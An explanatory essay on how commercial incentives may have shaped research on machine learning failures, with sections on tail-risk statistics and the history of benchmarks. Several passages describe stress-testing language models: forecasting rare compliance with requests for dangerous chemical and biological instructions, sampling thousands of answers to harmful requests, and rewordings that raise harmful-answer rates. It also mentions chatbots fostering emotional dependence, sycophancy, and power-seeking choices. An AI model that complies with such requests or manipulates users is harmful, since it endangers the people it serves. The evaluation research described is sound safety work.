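# How commercial deployment incentives have shaped which machine learning failures get studied

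## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The recognisable ways they go wrong are called failure modes. For example, a speech recogniser may invent words during a silence, or a chatbot may confidently state a falsehood. Researchers have written thousands of papers about some failure modes and almost none about others. Companies that sell machine learning also pay for much of the research on it, and one explanation for the unevenness is that this has led researchers to study errors that hurt sales and pass over errors that are rare or that hurt somebody other than the seller.

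Two failures of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show how much research attention can differ. One is hallucination, the tendency to present false or unsupported information as fact. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and found 14,648 on the limitations of language models. Hallucination was the third most common topic, behind reasoning and generalization. The other failure is emotional dependence, a user's unhealthy need for the chatbot. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, searched 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from five companies and six American universities. They counted about 22 on how the systems influence people's behaviour, and none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

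That zero may be too low, because Strauss and colleagues found papers by matching words in titles and abstracts. Their list for this topic included terms such as "addictive", "sycophancy" and "persuasive", so they could have missed a paper about "attachment" or "companionship". Work on the topic has also begun since then. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence, which scores ten models on such things as whether the chatbot claims to have feelings or undermines the user's other relationships. The problem is uncommon but real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

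### The terms

Suppose a hospital wants a program that looks for lung cancer in chest scans. Its developers take 100,000 scans that radiologists have already labelled and let the program learn from 90,000 of them, the training data. They hold back the other 10,000, the test data, to check the finished program. As Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, explain, the two sets come from the same source but share no examples. What the developers want to know is the generalization error, the chance that the program h gives the wrong label for a fresh scan x whose correct label is y:

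R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has every possible scan. The developers estimate it from the m scans in the test set:

R̂(h) = (1/m) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The term after the summation sign is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In-distribution accuracy is one minus this estimate, so a program that labels 9,600 of the 10,000 test scans correctly scores 96%. Every mistake adds the same amount to the sum, however much it harms the patient.

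Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers trained or tested a system on and the data it processes in use. This shift occurs with the cancer program when a second hospital starts using the program with a different make of scanner.

A rare high-stakes input is one that seldom occurs but on which an error does great harm, such as a scan of an uncommon and aggressive tumour. The danger from such inputs is called tail risk, and average test scores can hide it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes how a single label such as "lung cancer" groups tumours that look quite different, and reports performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Koenecke and colleagues about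 Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. About 1% of its transcripts contained text that the recording did not support, and roughly 38% of those fabrications were potentially harmful or misleading, or about four transcripts in a thousand. The usual measure, word error rate, compares a transcript with the words actually spoken, so it can't score recordings in which nobody spoke.

High accuracy on familiar data doesn't seem to bring good behaviour on unfamiliar data with it. If it did, an uneven research agenda would matter little. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) scored more than 500 models on in-distribution accuracy and four other properties, including robustness to distribution shift and the ability to flag inputs outside a system's competence. The five scores were largely independent of one another, with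 a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets.

A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score that researchers use to compare systems. A familiar example for language models is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. The system with the top score becomes the "state of the art", and other groups try to beat it. Some benchmarks measure harm instead of skill, but they mostly compute scores the same way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 distinguished milder harms from more serious ones.

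A deployment incentive is a gain or loss that a company expects from how its product performs in use. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) names three incentives for companies to do safety research: it can protect their reputation, help them comply with regulation, or make the product more useful. For example, researchers developed the method of training chatbots on human ratings of their answers for safety, and it also made the chatbots more helpful. Deployment incentives can draw research towards rare failures as well as away from them, because one notorious accident may damage a company more than many small errors. They are weakest where the failure is an externality, meaning that it harms people other than the company that could prevent it. If a teenager withdraws from friends and family in favour of a chatbot, the family bears most of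 the harm and the company keeps a loyal user. Courts can make companies pay for such harms, and Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits against Character.ai, a company that offers chatbot characters, over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers.

### Four routes from commerce to the research agenda

A company's incentives can change what researchers study only if they reach those researchers, most of whom work outside the company. They could plausibly do so by four routes, which can all operate at once.

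Companies build benchmarks, or favour some over others. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documentation. All five reported MMLU, but only two reported BBQ, a test of social bias, and only two reported TruthfulQA, which tries to elicit false statements. A doctoral student with a new method has good reason to report the number that everybody else reports. Companies can have this influence without building the benchmark themselves, since academics built MMLU and the companies adopted it.

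Products also make some errors visible. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a source and gets an invented one can post a picture of it the same day, whereas dependence develops slowly and in private. The timing of research on hallucination gives this explanation limited support. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Kostikova and colleagues found that hallucination's share of preprints on language models (papers that authors post before peer review) more than tripled from 2022 to 2023, which they connect with the wide deployment of language models. But papers on every sort of limitation were multiplying at the time, and when they looked at those papers alone, the upward trend for hallucination was not statistically significant.

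Companies can also influence research through money, computing power and jobs. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), 70% of new AI doctorate holders go directly into industry, and universities struggle to get the computing power that competitive models require. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded papers have grown in number and in citations, and that they increasingly cite one another. A young researcher who needs a company's computers this year and may want a job there in two years can be influenced without being told what to study.

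Companies also control what they publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons to keep safety research private: competitors could use the results to improve their own systems, foreign governments could use them too, and writing papers is a chore. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general fall in published papers between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They mention two possible causes, deliberate secrecy and the laboratory's shift from pure research to a product. Companies control the data as well. OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of attachment because it has their conversations, which outside researchers lack.

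### Three claims of rising strength

Arguments about industry's influence often mix three claims, each harder to establish than the one before: that industry is prominent in machine learning research, that industry and academia study different failures, and that commercial incentives caused the neglect of particular failures. People often use evidence for a weaker claim as if it settled a stronger one.

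The right evidence of prominence is bibliometric, meaning it comes from counting and classifying papers, authors, funders and citations. Whoever does the counting has to decide which institutions to include and how to credit a paper with authors from both universities and companies. Strauss and colleagues split each paper among institutions in proportion to its authors. On that basis, the six universities they included produced more than twice as many papers as the five companies (3,578 against 1,527) but received fewer citations (78,858 against 119,845). Such figures can show that industry's work is widely read, but not which failures it covers.

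To show that industry and academia study different failures, researchers would have to sort both sets of papers by the same scheme and compare shares instead of totals. Strauss and colleagues counted 53 academic papers on misinformation and 8 from companies. That ratio is nearly seven to one, compared with a little over two to one in their whole sample, so companies do seem to publish less on the subject than their share of the whole sample would predict. But eight papers is a small number, and it comes from a keyword search. Some fields have data covering longer periods. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) uses papers from three major conferences to trace how similar academic and industry research on language processing was from 2000 to 2022, but leaves causal analysis to later work.

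The causal claim is that researchers would have studied a given failure more if commercial incentives had been different. Counting the papers that exist cannot settle this alone, as the figures from Strauss and colleagues show. High-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up 4% of company papers and only 6% of academic papers. If commerce explains the neglect, it is odd that universities, which don't sell chatbots, studied these subjects only slightly more. The percentages are consistent with commercial incentives reaching universities through grants, jobs and benchmarks, but also with something else holding both groups back.

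Counting papers has two further problems. A company with no papers on a failure may have done no work on it, or a lot of work that it never published. Calling a failure "neglected" also requires a judgment about how much attention it deserves, which depends on how often it happens and how much damage it does. There may be few papers on a failure because it is a small problem.

Asking researchers what influenced them is not much better. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that scholars disagree about whether commerce has skewed academic agendas, and finds two weaknesses in earlier studies on both sides. Many relied on surveys and interviews, though researchers may not know what shapes their choices. Many also looked only at direct ties such as sponsorship, so they missed any influence on work that no company paid for.

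Better evidence would come from a change in incentives or resources that researchers did not cause. Economists have used this approach on related questions. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis used the unexpected arrival of Microsoft's Kinect to examine whether a new tool changes what computer scientists and electrical engineers study. The Kinect is a motion sensor that hackers soon adapted to other uses, and it automated some research tasks. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed researchers at 22 universities through large, temporary cuts to federal funding in their narrow fields. After the cuts, publications and high-tech start-ups fell and patenting rose. The group's earlier paper, *The Color of Money*, suggests a reason. It found that private money made up for a fall in the federal share and had the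 opposite effects to federal money, which the group attributed to private funders' wish to appropriate the results. The two funding studies make it believable that the source of money changes what researchers produce, but neither is about which machine learning failures get studied.

An equivalent test for machine learning might start from a law or court ruling that made companies pay for one kind of failure but not for a similar one. If research on the first then grew faster than research on the second, the incentive would be a good candidate for the cause. Internal records of projects that managers stopped, or papers they held back, would help to show how the incentive affected research. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* suggests comparing the years before and after ChatGPT. That is worth doing, but the launch brought new users, money and technical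 possibilities within a few months, and their effects would be hard to separate.

Evidence from other industries makes the causal claim plausible in advance. The University of Sydney (2018) describes a review of 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas in many fields; 19 of them showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. A tendency elsewhere is a reason to look for the same thing in machine learning, and it still leaves several other explanations to test:

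- Researchers may prefer failures that a computer can score against a known right answer.
- Rare failures may get little study because enough examples of them are hard and expensive to collect.
- Ranking systems by average accuracy may be a scientific habit that academics would have kept with no products in sight.
- Researchers' convictions about which dangers matter most may set the agenda, a possibility that fits the finding of Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, that work on AI safety and work on AI ethics form two largely separate literatures.
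- Outside researchers may want to study failures in real use and lack the logs to do it.
- Some failures may be so new that research has not had time to catch up.

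## Why can a high average score hide rare, costly failures?

An average score counts every input equally, so a kind of input that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data can lower the score by at most one ten-thousandth, however serious the failures on it are. This is true whether or not the system is sold. Commerce also matters, because the company that chooses a system may not bear the consequences of its errors.

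### Counting errors and counting costs

The error rate on a test set is the simplest case of a more general measure, the average loss of a model h over m test inputs:

L(h) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows with how wrong an answer is. For the error rate it is just 1 or 0. To take account of harm, developers can multiply each loss by a cost c(xᵢ), the damage that an error on that input would do:

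L_c(h) = (1/m) Σ c(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are critical and the rest are ordinary. An error on a critical input costs 10,000, and an error on an ordinary input costs 1. Model A gets 5% of ordinary inputs and 50% of critical ones wrong. Model B gets 6% of ordinary inputs and 5% of critical ones wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary inputs | 49,995 | 59,994 |
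| Errors on critical inputs | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Total cost of errors | 549,995 | 109,994 |

Model A would rank higher on any benchmark that uses accuracy, even though its errors cost five times as much. If A got all 100 critical inputs wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.005 percentage points.

B makes 45 fewer critical errors than A but 9,999 more ordinary ones, so B is the better choice only if a critical error does more damage than about 222 ordinary errors. Suppose the company that sells the system bears 1% of the damage from a critical error, and other people bear the rest. A critical error then costs the company 100, so A's errors cost it 54,995 in total and B's cost it 60,494. The company therefore does better by selling A, even if it knows all about the critical inputs.

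Weighting errors by cost also helps little if the test data contain hardly any critical inputs. A random test set of 10,000 inputs would include one critical input on average, and 37% of such sets would include none. Model A's true cost is about 5,500 per 10,000 inputs, but in about 61% of test sets it would make no critical error, and its measured cost would be around 500, against roughly 600 for B. The cost-weighted score would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order more often than not. Developers can avoid this by deliberately collecting critical inputs, as the makers of robustness benchmarks do for some kinds of difficult input, but they have to know what to collect.

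### What a clean test can rule out

Testers looking for a rare failure often see none, but this only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would see no failures less than one time in twenty.

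(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

After 10,000 test queries without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a product with a billion uses a day, that would mean 300,000 failures a day. Testers would need three billion queries without a failure to lower that upper bound to one failure a day. The real rate may be far lower, but testers can't tell from the 10,000 queries alone.

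The same calculation applies to road deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to cover without a death. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

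Even that is a best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to put an upper limit on their rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars are harder to assess because their failures are rarer.

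Ten years on, the driverless-taxi company Waymo has covered about the distance in that best case. Its crash-data page, *Safety Impact*, lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, which is a statistically significant difference. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a significant result on deaths alone. The total also combines many versions of the software, because separating them would weaken the statistics. The rule of three strictly applies only to one unchanging system, so a company that keeps updating its software will always have less evidence about the current version than its total suggests. Companies that replace their language models every few months have the same problem.

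### Forecasting from the worst queries

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong in any trial. Testers can learn more if they find out how close each query came to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They built it because a typical test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while the models in use answer billions a day.

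Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the thousandth time. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Take a set of test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each, for example by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones.
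2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. For each of them, find S(ψ), the share of test queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line: log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the point where S equals 1/n, with n the number of queries expected in use. There the score is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which about one query in n should reach. Turning it back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst query among n.

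Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The top end of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel, log S is close to a straight line. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore show how the risk grows from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%, and the line can be extended to estimate the risk for the worst 0.001%. The method avoids the limit set by the rule of three by measuring more about each query and making an assumption about the shape of the tail.

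The same figures yield the chance of at least one bad answer across n queries, with one answer to each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in 100,000 queries would be 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the overall risk could be high even when no single query often produced a bad answer.

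They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by a version of Anthropic's Claude. When they forecast the worst query among 90,000 from a sample of only 900, 86% of the forecasts were between a tenth of the true value and ten times it. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error there was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

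In most of these experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. This takes little compute but misses every other way to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and forecast whether the worst query would get a harmful answer more than half the time. Those forecasts were right 75% of the time. The method also worked on choices that nobody had tried to provoke, such as whether a model would pick the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question, although the model may behave differently in a freer setting.

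All of this assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied what happens when the number of queries grows, but not when the kind of query changes. They hope that past queries will often be a fair guide to future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. They also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, since checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

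### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The forecasts need good estimates of elicitation probabilities, which become harder to measure as models improve. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how safety training pushes undesirable answers into the tail of what a model produces, a point that resembles Kalra and Paddock's about safer cars. The paper adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry to estimate how likely those answers are.

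Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a tester can miss by looking at a single answer. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, without any trick wording. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. A separate model judged which answers were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

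| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A conventional test would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe, but after 10,000 answers they are ten percentage points apart. The right-hand column counts requests with at least one harmful answer, so a model that complied once in 10,000 tries counts the same as one that complied every time. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would show at least one false alarm. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge's error rate was lower, at least on Olmo's answers, but judging errors could still account for part of the rise in the other models.

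Few testers can afford 10,000 answers to every question. Angell and colleagues cut the number with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events. They draw k answers from a comparison model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for having used the wrong model:

Q̂ = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model under test would give answer xᵢ to the request, q(xᵢ) is the same probability for the comparison model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the comparison model gives harmful answers half the time, and the model under test is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Of 500 answers sampled from the comparison model, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500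 answers had been sampled from the model under test instead, they would probably have included no failures.

On average, the estimate equals the true probability, as long as the comparison model can produce every answer that the tested model can. The estimate becomes noisy if the two models are poorly matched. In the experiments, it agreed with brute-force sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination.

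Angell and colleagues had a way to estimate these probabilities with far less computation than brute force, so they could also check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, with no attempt to trick anybody. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide even to rewordings of it. The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions came close. That was a fairly easy test, since a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request on both sides.

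### Models seen only from outside

This kind of importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Methods that use a model's internal activity, such as the one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), also require this access. Companies keep the weights of their leading commercial models private, so outside researchers can use these methods only on models whose weights are public.

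Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, got round this with a method that only requires sending prompts and reading the replies. A fixed random procedure builds each prompt from 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary of a small open model. The search for rare behaviour then goes in stages. To find replies that run on for 20,000 tokens or more, the researchers start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest replies. They vary these until they have 1,000 prompts whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest of that 100, and then keep the top 100 again. Each stage stands for a factor of ten in probability. After three stages the estimate is:

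p̂ = 0.1³ × (share of the last 1,000 prompts whose replies reach 20,000 tokens)

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long was roughly 0.03%. The search took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

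Few people type random strings of tokens into a chatbot, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use. Replacing the small model that supplied the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The behaviour is also unusually convenient to study, because a computer can count tokens and the provider has its own reason to avoid wasted computing. A harm that falls on the user and takes human judgment to recognise would be much harder to test in thousands of automatic trials.

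The companies have their users' conversations, which are closer to the real distribution. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow such use of their data. For 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate OpenAI later saw in real use. Outsiders can do something similar with public data. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

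Replaying conversations works for fairly common failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a billion messages a day would include 5,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not turn up in a replay of a million, so the company still relies on people and programs that search deliberately for dangerous behaviour.

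### Inputs that nobody sampled

Every one of these methods starts from a supply of inputs, and its estimates apply to inputs of that sort. Suppose a share ε of real use consists of some kind of input that the test never included. After n clean trials, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about

(1 − ε)(3/n) + ε

because the trials leave open the possibility that the system fails on every input of the new kind. More testing shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. If ε is 0.1%, then even three billion clean queries leave room for a million failures in a billion uses.

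Waymo's figures don't cover driving in snow, and neither do the human figures it compares them with, because the cities where it operates get no appreciable snow, as Waymo notes. Driving another hundred million miles in Phoenix would not help anyone predict how the cars behave on an icy road.

The gaps are harder to list for language models. People may use a more capable model, or one with a new tool, in ways that do not appear in last month's conversations. Some failures also span more than the unit researchers sample. Angell and colleagues tested single questions, and OpenAI regenerates one reply at a time. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can build up over months of conversation in which each reply looks harmless on its own, so sampling more single replies would not reveal it.

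## How did average accuracy on a shared test set become the measure of progress?

A telephone company's laboratory tried comparing systems by their average score on shared data in 1959, but the practice became standard only after the American military adopted it in the 1980s to find out which of its research projects were working. Universities and internet companies then spread it to other fields. Only some of these groups had a product to sell. One product, a machine for reading bank checks, had to meet a more careful standard than the one set by the famous benchmark from the same research group.

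### Highleyman's punch cards

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters by computer, but each had tested its method only on its own samples. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of AT&T's Bell Labs wanted to compare the methods before anybody built a machine. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts that the two researchers had 50 people write out the 26 letters and ten digits, then scanned the 1,800 characters onto punch cards. A method with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on their data.

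Woody Bledsoe, one of that method's inventors, asked for the cards. According to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), he trained a program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may be the first time anyone divided data this way. The program got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the business-machine maker Burroughs, used the same split and cut the error rate to 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, while people misread 15.7%. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but he may have sent out fewer than twenty, and by 1963 he had left the field.

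### DARPA's contests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded much of the early work on AI with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to judge the projects and relied partly on how nervous the speakers looked. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, compared it to schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funding for it was scarce until the mid-1980s.

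In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first one in 1987, and some histories give Wayne credit for the whole idea. The arrangement became known as the common task framework:

1. The funder chooses a task that a computer can score, such as transcribing recorded sentences.
2. A neutral body collects examples, gives the competing teams the training data and holds back the test data. DARPA used the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency.
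3. Every team runs its system on the test data, and the neutral body scores all the results with one formula.
4. The scores go into a ranking. The teams share their methods, and the funder uses the ranking to decide whom to support.

The usual formula in speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words a speech recognition system replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" counts as one error, and so does transcribing "a" as "the". Koch and Peterson note that people at the time knew such scores were crude, because they ignored a word's meaning and its importance in the sentence.

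The test data could hide failures too. DARPA's speech programme paid for TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recordings by 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Hardt and Recht report that 578 of the speakers were white and 26 were Black. On a test with the same mix, a system that failed completely on Black speakers and worked perfectly for everyone else would still score about 96%.

Funders liked the framework because it made progress visible. Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher whom Hardt and Recht quote, called it "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and observed that charts of rising scores helped sell the programme to sponsors. Researchers were less keen at first, and one complained of "being in first grade again". But they could quickly see from a score whether an idea worked. Some who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour, and Orr and Kang report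 that some laboratories joined without DARPA money.

The contests could also settle arguments. In the first, Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the research company BBN entered a statistical model of a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next.

Companies took part from early on. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the framework's spread in speech recognition and machine translation to DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data. IBM, where Fred Jelinek led speech recognition research, wanted a machine that could take dictation. DARPA favoured problems with obvious military and commercial uses. Commercial interests therefore somewhat influenced what the tests covered, but the single score met a government agency's need to see what its grants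 had produced.

### The UCI repository

In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), put online a collection of datasets that came to supply much of the shared data in academic machine learning. He needed the datasets to compare his algorithms with other people's, and he thought it ridiculous that the field had no such service. Researchers adopted the collection quickly. By 1995 the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta was complaining at a conference that it let people publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms. The worry that benchmarks reward tiny gains in a score therefore predates Google, and it arose over data that an academic had given away.

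### Reading checks

In the mid-1990s, researchers at AT&T built a system to read the amounts on bank checks. A wrong amount is expensive for a bank to trace and correct, but the bank can avoid many of these errors by giving doubtful checks to a clerk. Researchers call a system's ability to pass uncertain cases to a person a reject option. Developers of a system with this option have to report the shares of cases it gets right, gets wrong and rejects, instead of a single number.

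Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio report in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* that their system read 50% of checks correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%. They judged this economically viable. A bank began using the system in June 1996, in machines made by NCR, and the system went on to read millions of checks a month.

For every million checks, this system read 510,000 so that clerks didn't have to, and it misread 10,000 of them. Its plain accuracy was only 50%, because that measure counts the checks left to clerks as wrong. Ignoring the price of the machine and the clerks' own mistakes, the system saved the bank money as long as an error cost less than 51 times as much as having a clerk read a check.

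Chow, who had worked with Highleyman's characters at Burroughs, is better known for a rule about when a system should reject. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost d, and let p be the probability of the most likely answer. If the system gives that answer, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − p. Rejecting always costs d. The system should therefore reject when

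1 − p > d, which is the same as p < 1 − d

If having a clerk read a check costs a fiftieth as much as an error, d is 0.02, and the system should reject any check when the probability p of its best guess is below 98%. If errors differ in cost, and an error on input x costs c(x), the system should reject when c(x)(1 − p) > d. A million-dollar check would then go to a clerk at a level of doubt that would be acceptable for a ten-dollar check.

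The rule works only if the probabilities are right. A system that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer on an unfamiliar input will give that answer instead of rejecting the input. A benchmark that took rejection into account would therefore have rewarded researchers for finding out when a system's confidence was misplaced. Plain accuracy doesn't reward this, because it counts every error the same regardless of the system's confidence.

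### What MNIST left out

Yann LeCun, one of the check reader's developers, and two colleagues made MNIST in the 1990s from handwriting that NIST had collected. They gave it away as a convenient test for other people's methods, and it became one of the most famous datasets in machine learning. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing one handwritten digit.

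The check reader had to find the amount on the check, separate the characters, recognise 95 different ones and identify junk that was not a character. MNIST contains only the ten digits, already cut out, scaled and centred. Every image has a correct label from 0 to 9, so a system never needs to reject an image as unreadable.

LeCun and his colleagues also removed a distribution shift. NIST had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students, whose writing was harder to read. MNIST mixes the two groups in both sets, so that a result does not depend on which group supplied the training data. This was a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it removed a ready-made test of how they perform when the handwriting changes.

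Rejection dropped out more gradually. When LeCun's group first compared algorithms on MNIST, it also calculated how many digits some of them would have to reject to bring their error rate down to 0.5%. The ranking that LeCun kept on a personal website listed only error rates. Hardt and Recht reproduce a version from February 1999, in which a neural network called LeNet-4 and two modified versions of it all have an error rate of 1.1%. Anyone choosing from the list would have had no reason to prefer the modified versions. Yet LeCun's group had found that both modifications made the network better at rejection, which could have been worth money to a bank.

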